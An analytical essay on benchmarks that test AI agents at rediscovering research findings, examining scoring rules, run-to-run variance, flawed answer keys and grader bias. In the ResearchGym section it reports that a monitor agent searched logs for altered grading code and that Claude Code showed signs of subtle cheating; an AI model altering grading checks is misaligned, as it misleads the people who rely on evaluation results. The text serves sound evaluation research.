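Suppose one agent recovers the same half of a finding in every run, while another recovers all of it in half of its runs and nothing in the rest. Both average 50%. More runs won't help the first agent, which always misses the same part. The second has an 87.5% chance of getting the full answer at least once in three runs, which is useful if someone can tell which run was right. That may be hard on a new question.

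Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs on each of two FIRE-Bench tasks. The first was to find out whether models can tell that someone is testing them, and the second was to find out whether models admit in their written reasoning that they used a hint. The standard deviation was 47.1 on the first task and 23.6 on the second. Since scores run from 0 to 100, the first task must have had two perfect runs and one that scored 0. On the second, every run must have scored at least about 33, and scores of 100, 50 and 50 would fit.

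In Station's language model task, the agents recovered an average of 18.5% of the sub-findings about using the structure of the outputs to make predictions. This average doesn't represent any of the three runs well, because one recovered 50% of the sub-findings and another none, so the third must have recovered about 6%.

Three runs are often too few to reveal such differences. An agent that succeeds completely half the time and fails the other half has a 25% chance of getting the same result in all three runs, which would make it look consistent. Testers should therefore publish the score of every run, and run each task more than three times when they want to measure an agent's reliability.

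## Valid answers that differ from the paper

Most of these scoring rules treat the source paper's finding as correct and as the only good answer. Under FIRE-Bench's rules, an agent that reports something else loses both precision and recall. Suppose an agent finds that the dip in the middle of a long input disappears when the distractors are easy to tell apart from the answer passage. That result could be true and more useful than reproducing the U-shaped curve, but it would lower the agent's score.

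The problem becomes more serious if developers train agents on such tests. Wang and colleagues hope to build thousands of tasks and reward agents for doing well on them. An agent trained that way could learn to prefer the conclusion a paper would probably contain, even when its own data supported a different one.

### FIRE-Bench's reply

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection and tried to measure how often it applies. They sorted the agents' false positives into four types:

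- contradictory: the claim conflicts with the published finding
- unrelated: it doesn't address the research question
- overgeneralized: it goes further than the evidence allows
- alternative: it is a plausible answer that the paper's own results don't support

A language model proposed a type for each claim after reading the source paper and the agent's log, and the authors reviewed its choices. The last column of the table shows how many points an agent's precision would gain if every alternative claim were right.

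| Agent | Contradictory | Unrelated | Overgeneralized | Alternative | Gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 65.5% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 10.9% | 5.2 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 70.9% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% | 5.8 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 66.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.9 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 42.0% | 47.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 2.8 |

Claude Code's precision was 52.1%, so 47.9% of its claims were false positives. Accepting all the alternative ones would add

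$$(1 - 0.521) \times 0.109 \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 points. F1 would rise by only about 2 points, because the agent would still have missed the published claims. If the sorting is right, valid alternatives explain little of the low scores. The samples may be small, though. Claude Code's percentages fit a sample of 55 claims, six of them alternative, and with so few claims the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

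A bigger weakness is that the sorting assumes the published finding is correct, which is what it is supposed to test. The sorting model is told that the finding is "the correct conclusion" and asked what error the agent made. A claim that conflicts with the paper therefore counts as contradictory even if the paper is wrong.

Contradictions are also far more common than alternatives, making up about 31% of all Claude Code's claims (0.479 × 0.655). If one in five of them were true, counting those as correct would raise its precision by about 6 points, more than counting every alternative claim as correct would. One in five is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues checked the contradictions only against the paper. Their analysis is good evidence that agents rarely give a different but compatible answer, but it doesn't measure how often an agent is right when it disagrees with the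 paper.

### Checking two contradictions

The task on race and medical costs comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 tend to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. Wang and colleagues publish a report written by an agent that reached the opposite conclusion for GPT-3.5-turbo.

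According to its report, this agent removed all signs of race from the notes of 100 patients and then queried GPT-3.5 about each patient under five racial labels. This is close to the source paper's design, although Wang and colleagues write that every agent they evaluated departed from that design. The median prediction was about $25,000 and seven days for every group, and when two labels were compared, the model gave identical answers about 80% of the time. The agent concluded that the model didn't predict disproportionately high costs for any racial group.

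Its evidence for this is thin, because the experiment was too small to settle the question. The agent could read only 182 of the model's 500 responses. If the failures were random, it had both answers it needed for only about 13 patients in each comparison (100 × 0.364²), and it can't have had many more than 36. The agent also admitted that its instructions had probably encouraged the model to ignore race. The average differences in cost, between $300 and $1,833, were too small to be significant and in the opposite direction from the paper's, with slightly lower costs for white patients.

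A null result on racial and ethnic bias in medical language models wouldn't be strange. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of such bias. Several found bias, but others found little or none, including one that found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy across racial and ethnic groups.

Wang and colleagues list a similar null result among their examples of agents' errors, next to the answer they expected. That answer is about recommendations for more expensive procedures, not predicted costs or hospital stays. It is copied word for word from the abstract of *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, a different study of a different model. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they scored the runs against that sentence. If they did, an agent that reproduced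 Yang and colleagues' result perfectly could have scored zero, and the very low scores on this task would be no evidence about the agents.

The agent that contradicted Huang and colleagues' title did so only for GPT-4o, where it reported that self-correction produced a large gain in math and a modest one on multi-step questions. On the older GPT-3.5, its results largely agreed with the paper. Two rounds of review lowered math accuracy from 83% to 80% and accuracy on everyday knowledge from 87% to 53%. One could conclude that Huang and colleagues were right about older models and that newer ones have learned to correct themselves.

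But only 63% of GPT-4o's first answers in math were marked right, compared with 83% for the weaker GPT-3.5 on the same dataset. GPT-4o is unlikely to be worse at school math, so some of its first answers were probably correct but in a format that the agent's program couldn't read, and the review rounds fixed the format. Only about 11 of the 30 first answers were marked wrong, so a person could check them all in a few minutes. Calling the claim contradictory doesn't distinguish a new fact about GPT-4o from a bug in the agent's program.

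### When the paper is out of date

A finding about language models describes the particular models tested, and agents usually work with newer ones. The U-shaped curve is a good test of how much this difference matters.

Several recent models still do poorly on material in the middle of a long input. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on school math problems, each placed in filler text, with 50 problems per condition. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens and the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4%, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi K2.5 40%. Adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models tested to within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end alone. Repeating the problem in the middle helped less, raising Kimi K2.5 to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash to 70% but leaving the Qwen model at 4%. The failures therefore depend mainly on the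 problem's position rather than the number of copies.

These results compare the middle with the end but leave out the beginning, so they don't establish the whole curve. Solving a problem surrounded by filler is also a different task from finding an answer among similar passages.

Researchers disagree about what causes the curve, and their explanations lead to different expectations for future models. Chowdhury attributes it to the architecture. Each position in the input can draw only on earlier positions, so the first words influence everything that follows, while direct connections between layers preserve the last word's influence. The influence of words in the middle shrinks extremely fast as the number of layers grows. Untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2 already show the pattern, so any model with this design probably has some tendency toward it.

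*Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) instead traces the U-shaped curve to training. Tasks that require a model to recall much earlier material favor the beginning of the input, tasks that rely on recent material favor the end, and training on both produces the curve. The paper also finds weaker position effects in more complex models. If training is the main cause, the curve could fade as models grow and their training changes.

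Bias findings also vary between models. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, researchers added demographic details to questions about dental X-rays. The treatment plan changed in 9.0% of cases for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The diagnosis changed most often for Claude (14.1%), followed by GPT-5.4 (7.4%) and Gemini (3.2%). An agent could reach a different answer from the paper's just by using another company's model or measuring another outcome.

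Testers can avoid this by giving the agent the original model, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo for *Lost in the Middle*, but only while its provider still offers it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits a study that used 15 models between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten of them were no longer available.

Moving the experiment to a newer model can also break it. The same audit sent one prompt to 11 current models, and eight failed under a tight output limit but succeeded under a higher one. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses up the limit. The agent that found the U-shape in GPT-3.5-turbo allowed only 24 tokens per answer. With that limit, a reasoning model might run out of tokens before answering, and its accuracy would be zero at every position.

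Some published findings are wrong, and others depend on details that a later study changes, as may have happened with the subliminal-learning result. When nobody can rerun the original experiment, it's hard to tell a mistaken finding from an outdated one. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started from 69 software engineering articles that used OpenAI's models, and its researchers could partly reproduce only two. The other 67 weren't necessarily wrong. Eight studies didn't name the model they used, so nobody could repeat them exactly.

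If testers reran the source paper's experiment before the test, using the same models as the agent, they would catch both outdated and mistaken findings. If the U-shaped curve no longer appeared, they could change the expected answer or drop the task. But an agent that found a different true result would still get no credit.

### Accepting any method that works

ResearchGym removes a paper's technique from its code and gives an agent credit for any replacement that performs well, which solves this problem for methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues also put each missing technique back and confirmed that it roughly reproduced the published scores, so agents are compared with a human result that works in the test environment.

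The five tasks are based on papers chosen by hand from a set of 90, which had been filtered from 1,387 papers that conferences had selected as highlights. The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same technique to another dataset or setting. Each task has one primary sub-task. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted every task three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it beat the strongest older technique on the primary sub-task in only one of the 15 runs.

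That run also beat the paper's solution in a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, such as medical readings taken over several hours. A good explanation identifies the data points that the prediction depends on. The test overwrites those points, with average values in one version and zeros in the other, and measures how much the prediction changes. A larger change gives a better score.

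| Technique | Replaced with averages | Replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest older technique | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| The paper's technique | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| The agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent beat the paper by 27% on one version but did worse than the older technique on the other. It comes out ahead overall only because Garikaparthi and colleagues average the two ratios:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.589}{0.463} + \frac{0.525}{0.602}\right) \approx 1.07$$

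Whether this technique is really better depends on which version one trusts, and the score alone can't settle that.

Later agents didn't repeat the success. Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 62% of the papers' scores. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 24%, mainly because it produced no valid result on the primary sub-task in three of the five tasks. Claude Code came closest to matching a paper on continual learning, which means teaching a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. It reached 98.5% of the published score, slightly below the older technique's 99% or so.

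The agents also made little use of their freedom to choose an approach. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, their methods had different names but always combined small added sets of parameters with a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier categories. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that agents often take their approach from the older techniques in the code they receive.

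A low score doesn't mean the agent's approach was bad, either. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the GPT-5 agent the paper's main idea, it still did worse than the older techniques. In one task, the agent understood the idea and planned to train a generator of artificial experience for a learning program, but the generator never produced any data. The agent scored 71, while the paper's method scored about 4,100.

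Like other tests that reward a score, ResearchGym doesn't assess the agent's explanation, and the agent still has to pursue the goal that the original paper measured. Rewarding any route to a high score also rewards cheating unless someone checks for it. Garikaparthi and colleagues use a separate agent to search the logs for altered grading code and suspiciously perfect results, and they report signs of subtle cheating by Claude Code.

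### Asking what a mechanism explains

In EurekaBench, an agent has to explain a puzzling observation, and its explanation doesn't have to match the one in a paper. Geng and colleagues worked with ten scientists to write 306 yes-or-no questions about what a good explanation should make clear. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, one of the nine questions is whether the explanation shows why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Any mechanism that does so can earn the point.

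An agent can run experiments for up to four hours, usually in a simulator, and then submits a written mechanism, a program that implements it and its laboratory notes. The grading has three parts. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, first check the mechanism against basic assumptions of the field. The program then makes predictions on data that the agent hasn't seen, and each prediction criterion $i$ earns a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Finally, the judges decide for each insight question whether the answer follows from the mechanism ($y_i = 1$) or not ($y_i = 0$). With $n_P$ prediction criteria and $n_I$ insight questions, the two scores are

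$$S_P = \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P} s_i \qquad\qquad S_I = \frac{1}{n_I}\sum_{i=1}^{n_I} y_i$$

The overall score pools the points from both parts, but falls to zero if the mechanism violates any basic assumption:

$$S = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum s_i + \sum y_i}{n_P + n_I} & \text{if the mechanism satisfies every assumption} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a mechanism for the ice shelf problem earns 2.1 points on three prediction criteria and answers four of the nine insight questions. Its overall score is (2.1 + 4) ÷ 12, or about 51%. If it violated one basic assumption, its score would be zero.

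The judges can use the same simulator as the agent. If a mechanism implies a result that the agent never tested, a judge can run the experiment to check it, but may not change the mechanism or fill gaps from its own knowledge. This is much fairer to an unexpected explanation than comparing its wording with the paper's would be.

| Agent or group | Overall | Prediction | Insight | Problems with a violated assumption |
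|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

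The best agents almost match human scientists at prediction but are far behind them on insight. Good predictions are also a poor guide to insight. When two agents differed on both scores for the same problem, the one with better predictions had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

The gap with humans is probably smaller than it looks. Geng and colleagues drew some of the insight questions from the human scientists' own findings, which gives the human mechanisms an advantage. When they showed Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance, insight contributed 32.5 points more to its overall score on a problem about a worm's nervous system and 15.8 points more on one about a fusion reactor. Two problems give only a rough measure, but an agent evidently loses many points because it doesn't know which consequences of its mechanism the graders care about.

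The judges' own work also contributed to the agent's score. In a second evaluation, where the judges had no simulator and credited only insights that the agent had stated and tested itself, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The first score measures what a skilled reader can learn from the mechanism, while the second is closer to what the agent discovered.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still gets no insight credit if its mechanism explains something the list of questions doesn't cover. Experts who reviewed some of the submissions also found that the judges could give confident statements too much credit.

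In another worm problem, the agents had to use a simulation of a worm's neurons to explain how its nervous system switches between forward and backward movement. GPT-6 Astra's evidence didn't fit the question, because it found that at the default settings, the neurons for both directions mostly became active together. It wrote that it could not "honestly claim to have discovered" the switching mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1's notes also describe a test in which the two groups of neurons never alternated.

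Geng and colleagues present both reports as failures to explain the whole phenomenon. Real worms do switch direction, so the agents may have missed the right experiment. But the simulation may be unable to produce the switch at those settings, in which case the agents described it correctly. An expert would have to test whether it can.

### Grading the evidence instead of the answer

*TruthInsightBench* relies least on an expected answer. Its 40 tasks come from studies in ten scientific fields, published between 2018 and 2024. Each agent receives data and a neutral goal, decides what the data support, and writes a report. A judge model grades every claim in the report on 29 items in six groups. The last column shows the range of average results for the four coding agents tested.

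| What the judge looks for | Points | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable chain from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| The result survives changes in the sample or analysis | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls rule out other explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| The claim also holds on independent data | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| The claim adds something to earlier literature | 10 | 83–87% |
| The report describes a future test that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

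Each item earns full, half or no credit, and only for analyses that the agent actually ran. A well-supported null result can earn as much as a positive one. The score for a whole task is

$$R = 0.60\,S_1 + 0.20\,S_2 + B_{\text{yield}} + B_{\text{match}} - P$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scores of the agent's two best distinct claims, out of 100. $B_{\text{yield}}$ gives up to 10 points for having several claims of reasonable quality, and $B_{\text{match}}$ gives up to 10 for agreeing with the study's two main findings. $P$ subtracts 5 points for each claim whose direction the results clearly contradict, up to 10 in total.

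Suppose an agent matches neither of the study's findings but makes three other claims that score 70, 50 and 45. It gets 52 points for the best two and 8 for having three good claims, 60 in total. Another agent matches both findings, but its evidence is weaker and its two claims score 50 and 40. It gets 38 points for the claims, 6 for their number and 10 for the match, 54 in total. Under FIRE-Bench's rules, the second agent would score higher.

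Memory also matters less here than in an ordinary rediscovery test. The models were probably trained on some of these older studies, but repeating the findings without evidence earns at most 10 points.

The four agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 overall, too close to rank. All of them ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the comparison is between the programs that direct the model and gives little evidence about what stronger models can do. The near-zero result for independent data is partly due to the benchmark, because some tasks supply only one dataset.

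This freedom also means that a high score doesn't show the claim is true. For example, the agent that tests the middle position with 30 passages and the ends with only 10 could still earn most of the 45 points for traceability, because its files could show exactly how it got its numbers. It would lose at most 15 points for the missing control, even though that flaw invalidates its conclusion. The penalty for false claims wouldn't apply, because the agent's results agree with what it wrote. A single judge model makes all these decisions with its reasoning mode switched off, and *TruthInsightBench* leaves checking the judge's consistency to future work.

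Testers could combine this approach with an ordinary rediscovery test. They would first compare each of the agent's claims with the paper, then send only those that contradict it to a grader who hasn't seen the paper. The grader would inspect the evidence, rerun the agent's code and look for missing controls. For Claude Code on FIRE-Bench, the grader would check a little under a third of the claims. The results would show how often the agent was right and the paper was wrong or out of date.

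## What agents have recovered, and where they fail

Agents recover simple findings fairly often but usually don't reach the explanation behind them. The evidence comes mainly from three tests that used very different models and budgets. FIRE-Bench is the largest and has the oldest results.

### FIRE-Bench in 2025

Wang and colleagues ran four agents on the 30 core tasks, three times each, mostly in August 2025. Most runs took less than an hour, and the average cost per task was under a dollar. The last three columns of the table give the average F1 on the easy, medium and hard tasks.

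| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 27.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 | 62.6 | 49.1 | 20.9 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 61.8 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 | 46.8 | 32.2 | 22.0 |

The two OpenHands rows differ only in the model. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 added 15 points on the easy tasks, where the experiment was simple to design. It added 6 points on the medium tasks and almost nothing on the hard ones.

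All four agents averaged at least 50 on only four tasks: *Lost in the Middle*, and one each on simulated people, hallucinations that build on one another, and whether written reasoning helps models plan. Wang and colleagues find that agents do best when the experiment follows almost directly from the question.

On some tasks, only one agent succeeded. One source paper found that a model often reasons its way to a better answer if it starts from a less likely first word. Claude Code averaged 82.6 on the task based on this paper, and no other agent scored above 26.4.

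The four models came out between April and August 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. The FIRE-Bench leaderboard still listed only those four in March 2026. Newer models passed up to 95% of the tasks in BioStudyBench, so they would probably do better on FIRE-Bench too, though BioStudyBench tasks require analyzing existing data rather than designing an experiment.

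### How much depended on the run

The averages hide large differences between runs of the same agent on the same task. If an agent scores $x$ in one run and zero in the other two, its mean and standard deviation are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{x}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{SD} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,x}{3} \approx 1.41 \times \text{mean}$$

When an agent scores above zero in only one of three runs on a task, the standard deviation of its scores is 1.41 times their mean. No other set of three non-negative scores gives a ratio that high. The published scores have this ratio on nine of the 30 tasks for OpenHands with o4-mini, five for OpenHands with GPT-5, five for Codex and one for Claude Code. In total, the agent earned all its credit in a single run in one in six combinations of agent and task.

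Claude Code's lead therefore comes partly from having a smaller share of runs that failed completely, which raises its average even if its best runs are no better than the other agents'.

### Ten tasks from other fields

Wang and colleagues also ran three of the agents on the ten extra tasks on computer vision and neural networks, leaving out Claude Code to save money. They write that all three averaged below 25, but in their task scores Codex averages 30.2, OpenHands with o4-mini 23.4, and OpenHands with GPT-5 13.3.

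Codex's higher average comes from one task, which was to determine whether separately trained networks learn to classify images in the same order. Codex scored 87.4 on that task and averaged 23.9 on the other nine. No agent averaged more than 35 on any of the five vision tasks.

Wang and colleagues think practical problems mattered more here than in the core tasks. The vision tasks often required agents to set up outside datasets, and some of the neural network tasks needed long training runs. Low scores on these tasks are therefore weaker evidence of poor scientific reasoning.

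### Where the errors arose

To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues gave a language model the agent's full log, the source paper and the expected answer. It had to name the first stage at which each error arose, and the researchers then reviewed its choices. Their website gives this division:

| Stage | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Planning the research | 73.6% |
| Writing the code | 3.0% |
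| Running the experiment | 5.6% |
| Analyzing the results and drawing conclusions | 17.8% |

The small share for code shows that even the agents of 2025 could usually build the experiment they had planned. The large share for planning is partly due to how the instructions define errors. For missed findings, one type of planning error is using a different method from the human researchers. "Analysis failure" applies only to agents that ran the same experiment as the paper and misread the results, and the model has to check for planning errors first. An agent that chose a sound but different experiment and then misread its data would therefore count as having planned badly.

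### The missing control in the racial-bias task

The task on race and medical costs is Wang and colleagues' main example of bad planning. In the source study, Yang and colleagues removed every sign of race from descriptions of 200 patients before adding racial labels.

Removing the original cues is essential. If a note still describes a patient as African American, adding the label "white" gives the model conflicting signals. Its outputs could then be similar for both labels even if the model is biased.

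According to Wang and colleagues, every agent skipped this step and added labels to notes that still contained such cues. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero in all three runs, and Codex averaged 10.5. OpenHands with o4-mini scored highest, at 34.2, although it was the weakest agent overall.

The missing control can't be the whole explanation, because one agent reported removing the cues and found no significant difference between the groups. Also, the expected answer that Wang and colleagues print for this task comes from a different study.

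Wang and colleagues' website gives another version of the expected answer. Besides higher costs for white patients, it includes overly optimistic survival predictions and links between race and particular diseases. The question given to the agents mentions neither. If they graded against this version, an agent with a perfect experiment on costs and hospital stays would still have missed most of the answer. Agents that left out the control made a serious mistake, but their scores of zero may also reflect a bad answer key.

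### Station in 2026

Du and Chung used newer models and gave them much more support. Each Station run starts with six agents, three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two using Claude Opus 4.8 and one using GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 rounds, called ticks, and every agent acts once per tick. The agents choose their own directions, send experiments to a coding assistant, exchange messages and publish papers for one another. A reviewer agent decides which papers to accept.

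Du and Chung compared Station with two other systems. AI Scientist-v2 searches through a tree of experiments, and they tested it with each of the three models. In Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent assigns work to other agents. Both systems got at least as much experiment time as Station used on average, which ranged from 18 to 64 hours depending on the task.

Station recovered 62.7% of the sub-findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. The table divides each task into groups of sub-findings and gives the best result from any comparison system in each row.

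| Task and group of sub-findings | Station | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| **Puzzle-playing network** | **75.8%** | **19.2%** |
| Its activity predicts future moves | 99.1% | 52.8% |
| How it builds and revises plans | 63.9% | 8.3% |
| Changing the activity changes the plan | 60.5% | 0% |
| **Language model outputs** | **70.4%** | **37.0%** |
| The outputs have low-rank structure | 100% | 97.2% |
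| The same relations hold for new continuations | 92.6% | 13.9% |
| The relations can predict other outputs | 18.5% | 5.6% |
| **Memory in recurrent networks** | **41.9%** | **11.1%** |
| How linear networks store and slowly forget | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| How nonlinear networks suddenly forget | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| How networks divide limited memory | 53.7% | 0% |

The pattern is clearest in the language model task. Every system found the low-rank structure, which takes one fairly standard analysis. Only Station regularly tested whether the relations it had found in one set of outputs also held for new text. Even Station rarely took the last step of using those relations to predict what the model would write.

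In the puzzle task, changing the network's activity was harder than reading future moves from it, because the agent first had to find the right pattern of activity and then build on it. The other systems often started by choosing unsuitable things to look for, and nearly everything they tried later depended on that choice.

Du and Chung call one cause of these failures the streetlight effect, after the joke about a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Agents choose questions that are easy to study and then argue that those questions are important. For example, they prefer improving memory performance to explaining how networks forget.

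On the memory task, Station recovered 41.9% with about 7 million tokens of output, while AI Scientist-v2 produced between 31 and 61 million per run and never averaged more than 11.1%. Greater use of the models therefore doesn't explain Station's lead. But Station combined models from three companies, while each AI Scientist-v2 run used one model. Du and Chung acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this mixture from the effect of letting agents choose their own directions.

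### Making agents stay with a question

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from giving up on difficult questions. The first is the Supervisor. When the position is vacant, a GPT agent that has published a paper becomes Supervisor and stops doing its own research. Every other experienced agent must send the Supervisor a proposal that explains why a human researcher would care about the question and promises to work on it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on progress every 10 or 20 ticks and refuses nearly all requests to change direction early. It may not suggest research topics.

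The second is Meta Reflection, the self-review from an outside expert's viewpoint described earlier, which takes place every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 writes it whichever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung found GPT agents more rigorous and neutral judges of research. One agent had been studying how the puzzle network keeps track of walls and corridors. GPT-5.5 wrote in the reflection that this had little to do with planning, and the agent applied the same analysis to the movable boxes instead.

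Without these two mechanisms, the result on the puzzle task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was especially large for experiments that change the network's activity. The average time an agent spent on one project also fell, from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks.

The two mechanisms account for only part of Station's advantage. The best other system recovered 19.2% on this task, 56.6 points less than Station. Removing the mechanisms lowered Station's recovery by 17.9 points, a little under a third of that gap. Du and Chung always removed both together, so their experiment can't show which one helped.

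It is also unclear whether the mechanisms worked by making agents more persistent. After 100 ticks, Station had recovered 72.4% on the puzzle task. By then, no agent could have completed two 60-tick commitments, and each had gone through at most two scheduled reflections. Across all three tasks, the score rose only from 61.2% at tick 100 to 62.7% at tick 300. The mechanisms may instead have helped early by making agents choose better questions. Du and Chung don't report the score at tick 100 without the mechanisms, which would show whether the difference in scores had appeared by then.

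They also report that agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of 92 reflections. They give no figure for how often agents did so at other times, so this result doesn't show whether reflection made it more likely.

More time could lower a score. In one run of the memory task, recovery of the sub-findings about sudden forgetting fell from 59.3% at tick 100 to no more than 14.8% at the end. The agents may have found evidence against their earlier claims, or the agent that writes the final report may have left those findings out, since its instructions allow it to omit less important results when there are too many.

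### Proposals outside the source paper

Station's agents also pursued questions that the source papers didn't cover. For the puzzle task, Du and Chung asked one of the source paper's authors to rate 24 such proposals. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

Chung co-wrote that source paper, so the rater was either Chung or a co-author. A rater with that connection might have favored Station, which makes the low scores more believable. But someone who has already answered a question one way may also undervalue other approaches. The ratings would be more informative if the same person had also scored proposals from human researchers, without knowing which proposals were Station's. Many human ideas would probably also get a 1 or 2.

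These ratings cover only the proposals that didn't overlap with the paper, so they don't contradict the 75.8% figure. An agent can find most of a known result and still spend much of its time on questions that experts consider unimportant.

### The shadow evaluations

The results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* look much worse. In the summer of 2026, the researchers took questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for experiments, and full internet access.

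The first question was about personality traits in language models. Further training can make a model more cheerful or more cautious by changing its weights, the numbers it has learned. The agent had to find out whether traits correspond to separate directions in the weights that can be measured and combined, and whether these directions affect some behavior that the agent hadn't trained.

The second was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records, after seeing some labeled examples. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds only when accuracy falls and that relies on a feature specific to this type of model.

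Each original paper's lead author graded the agent's work with a conference review form. David Africa gave the agent's paper on personality 2 out of 6, a rejection, and Viet Nguyen gave its paper on alarms 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

The agents had little trouble with the technical work. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer rewrites. Both papers still exceeded the page limit, and the conference would have rejected them for that alone.

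### Good ideas dropped after small tests

Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and rejected them when the results were poor. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so each rejection left them with less interesting ones.

The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. It never tried the other two methods it had planned. Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand. The agent also measured a trait mostly by counting words associated with it. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this test could make the method look more successful than it was.

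The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all signals will fail. But Nguyen agreed, from experience, that these particular signals don't work.

As an alternative, the agent proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and only 0.60 on real ones, on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5. Nguyen considered the method a copy of earlier work.

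A separate agent reviewed the agents' drafts about 15 times and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as Africa and Nguyen, but usually alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They stopped with about 60% of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.

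The agents' honesty was better than their judgment, and the researchers found no invented or hidden results in the final papers. The personality agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, which overturned its main claim. It also produced one result that Africa found significant: a model can pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving seriously harmful answers.

### A second model and a different system

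A bug in OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents, had forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times. To check whether the software had hurt their performance, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, but only for the question about alarms.

By contrast, this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

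The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it is weaker evidence than the first two runs because the paper reports no grade from Nguyen for it. Its assessment comes from the researchers and AI reviews.

### Graders who know their own answer

Africa's notes contain a direct sign that knowing their own answer can affect graders. In a side comment meant to stay out of the review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper," which was to create a space of traits that developers could search when training future models. The question given to the agent didn't mention this aim.

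Most of the criticism doesn't depend on such knowledge. The reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, also objected to the hand-picked traits, the word-counting measure and the overly broad negative conclusion. Its usual verdict was "weak reject," which was milder than the human grades. Bias could explain some of that difference, but the reviewing agent may just have been too lenient.

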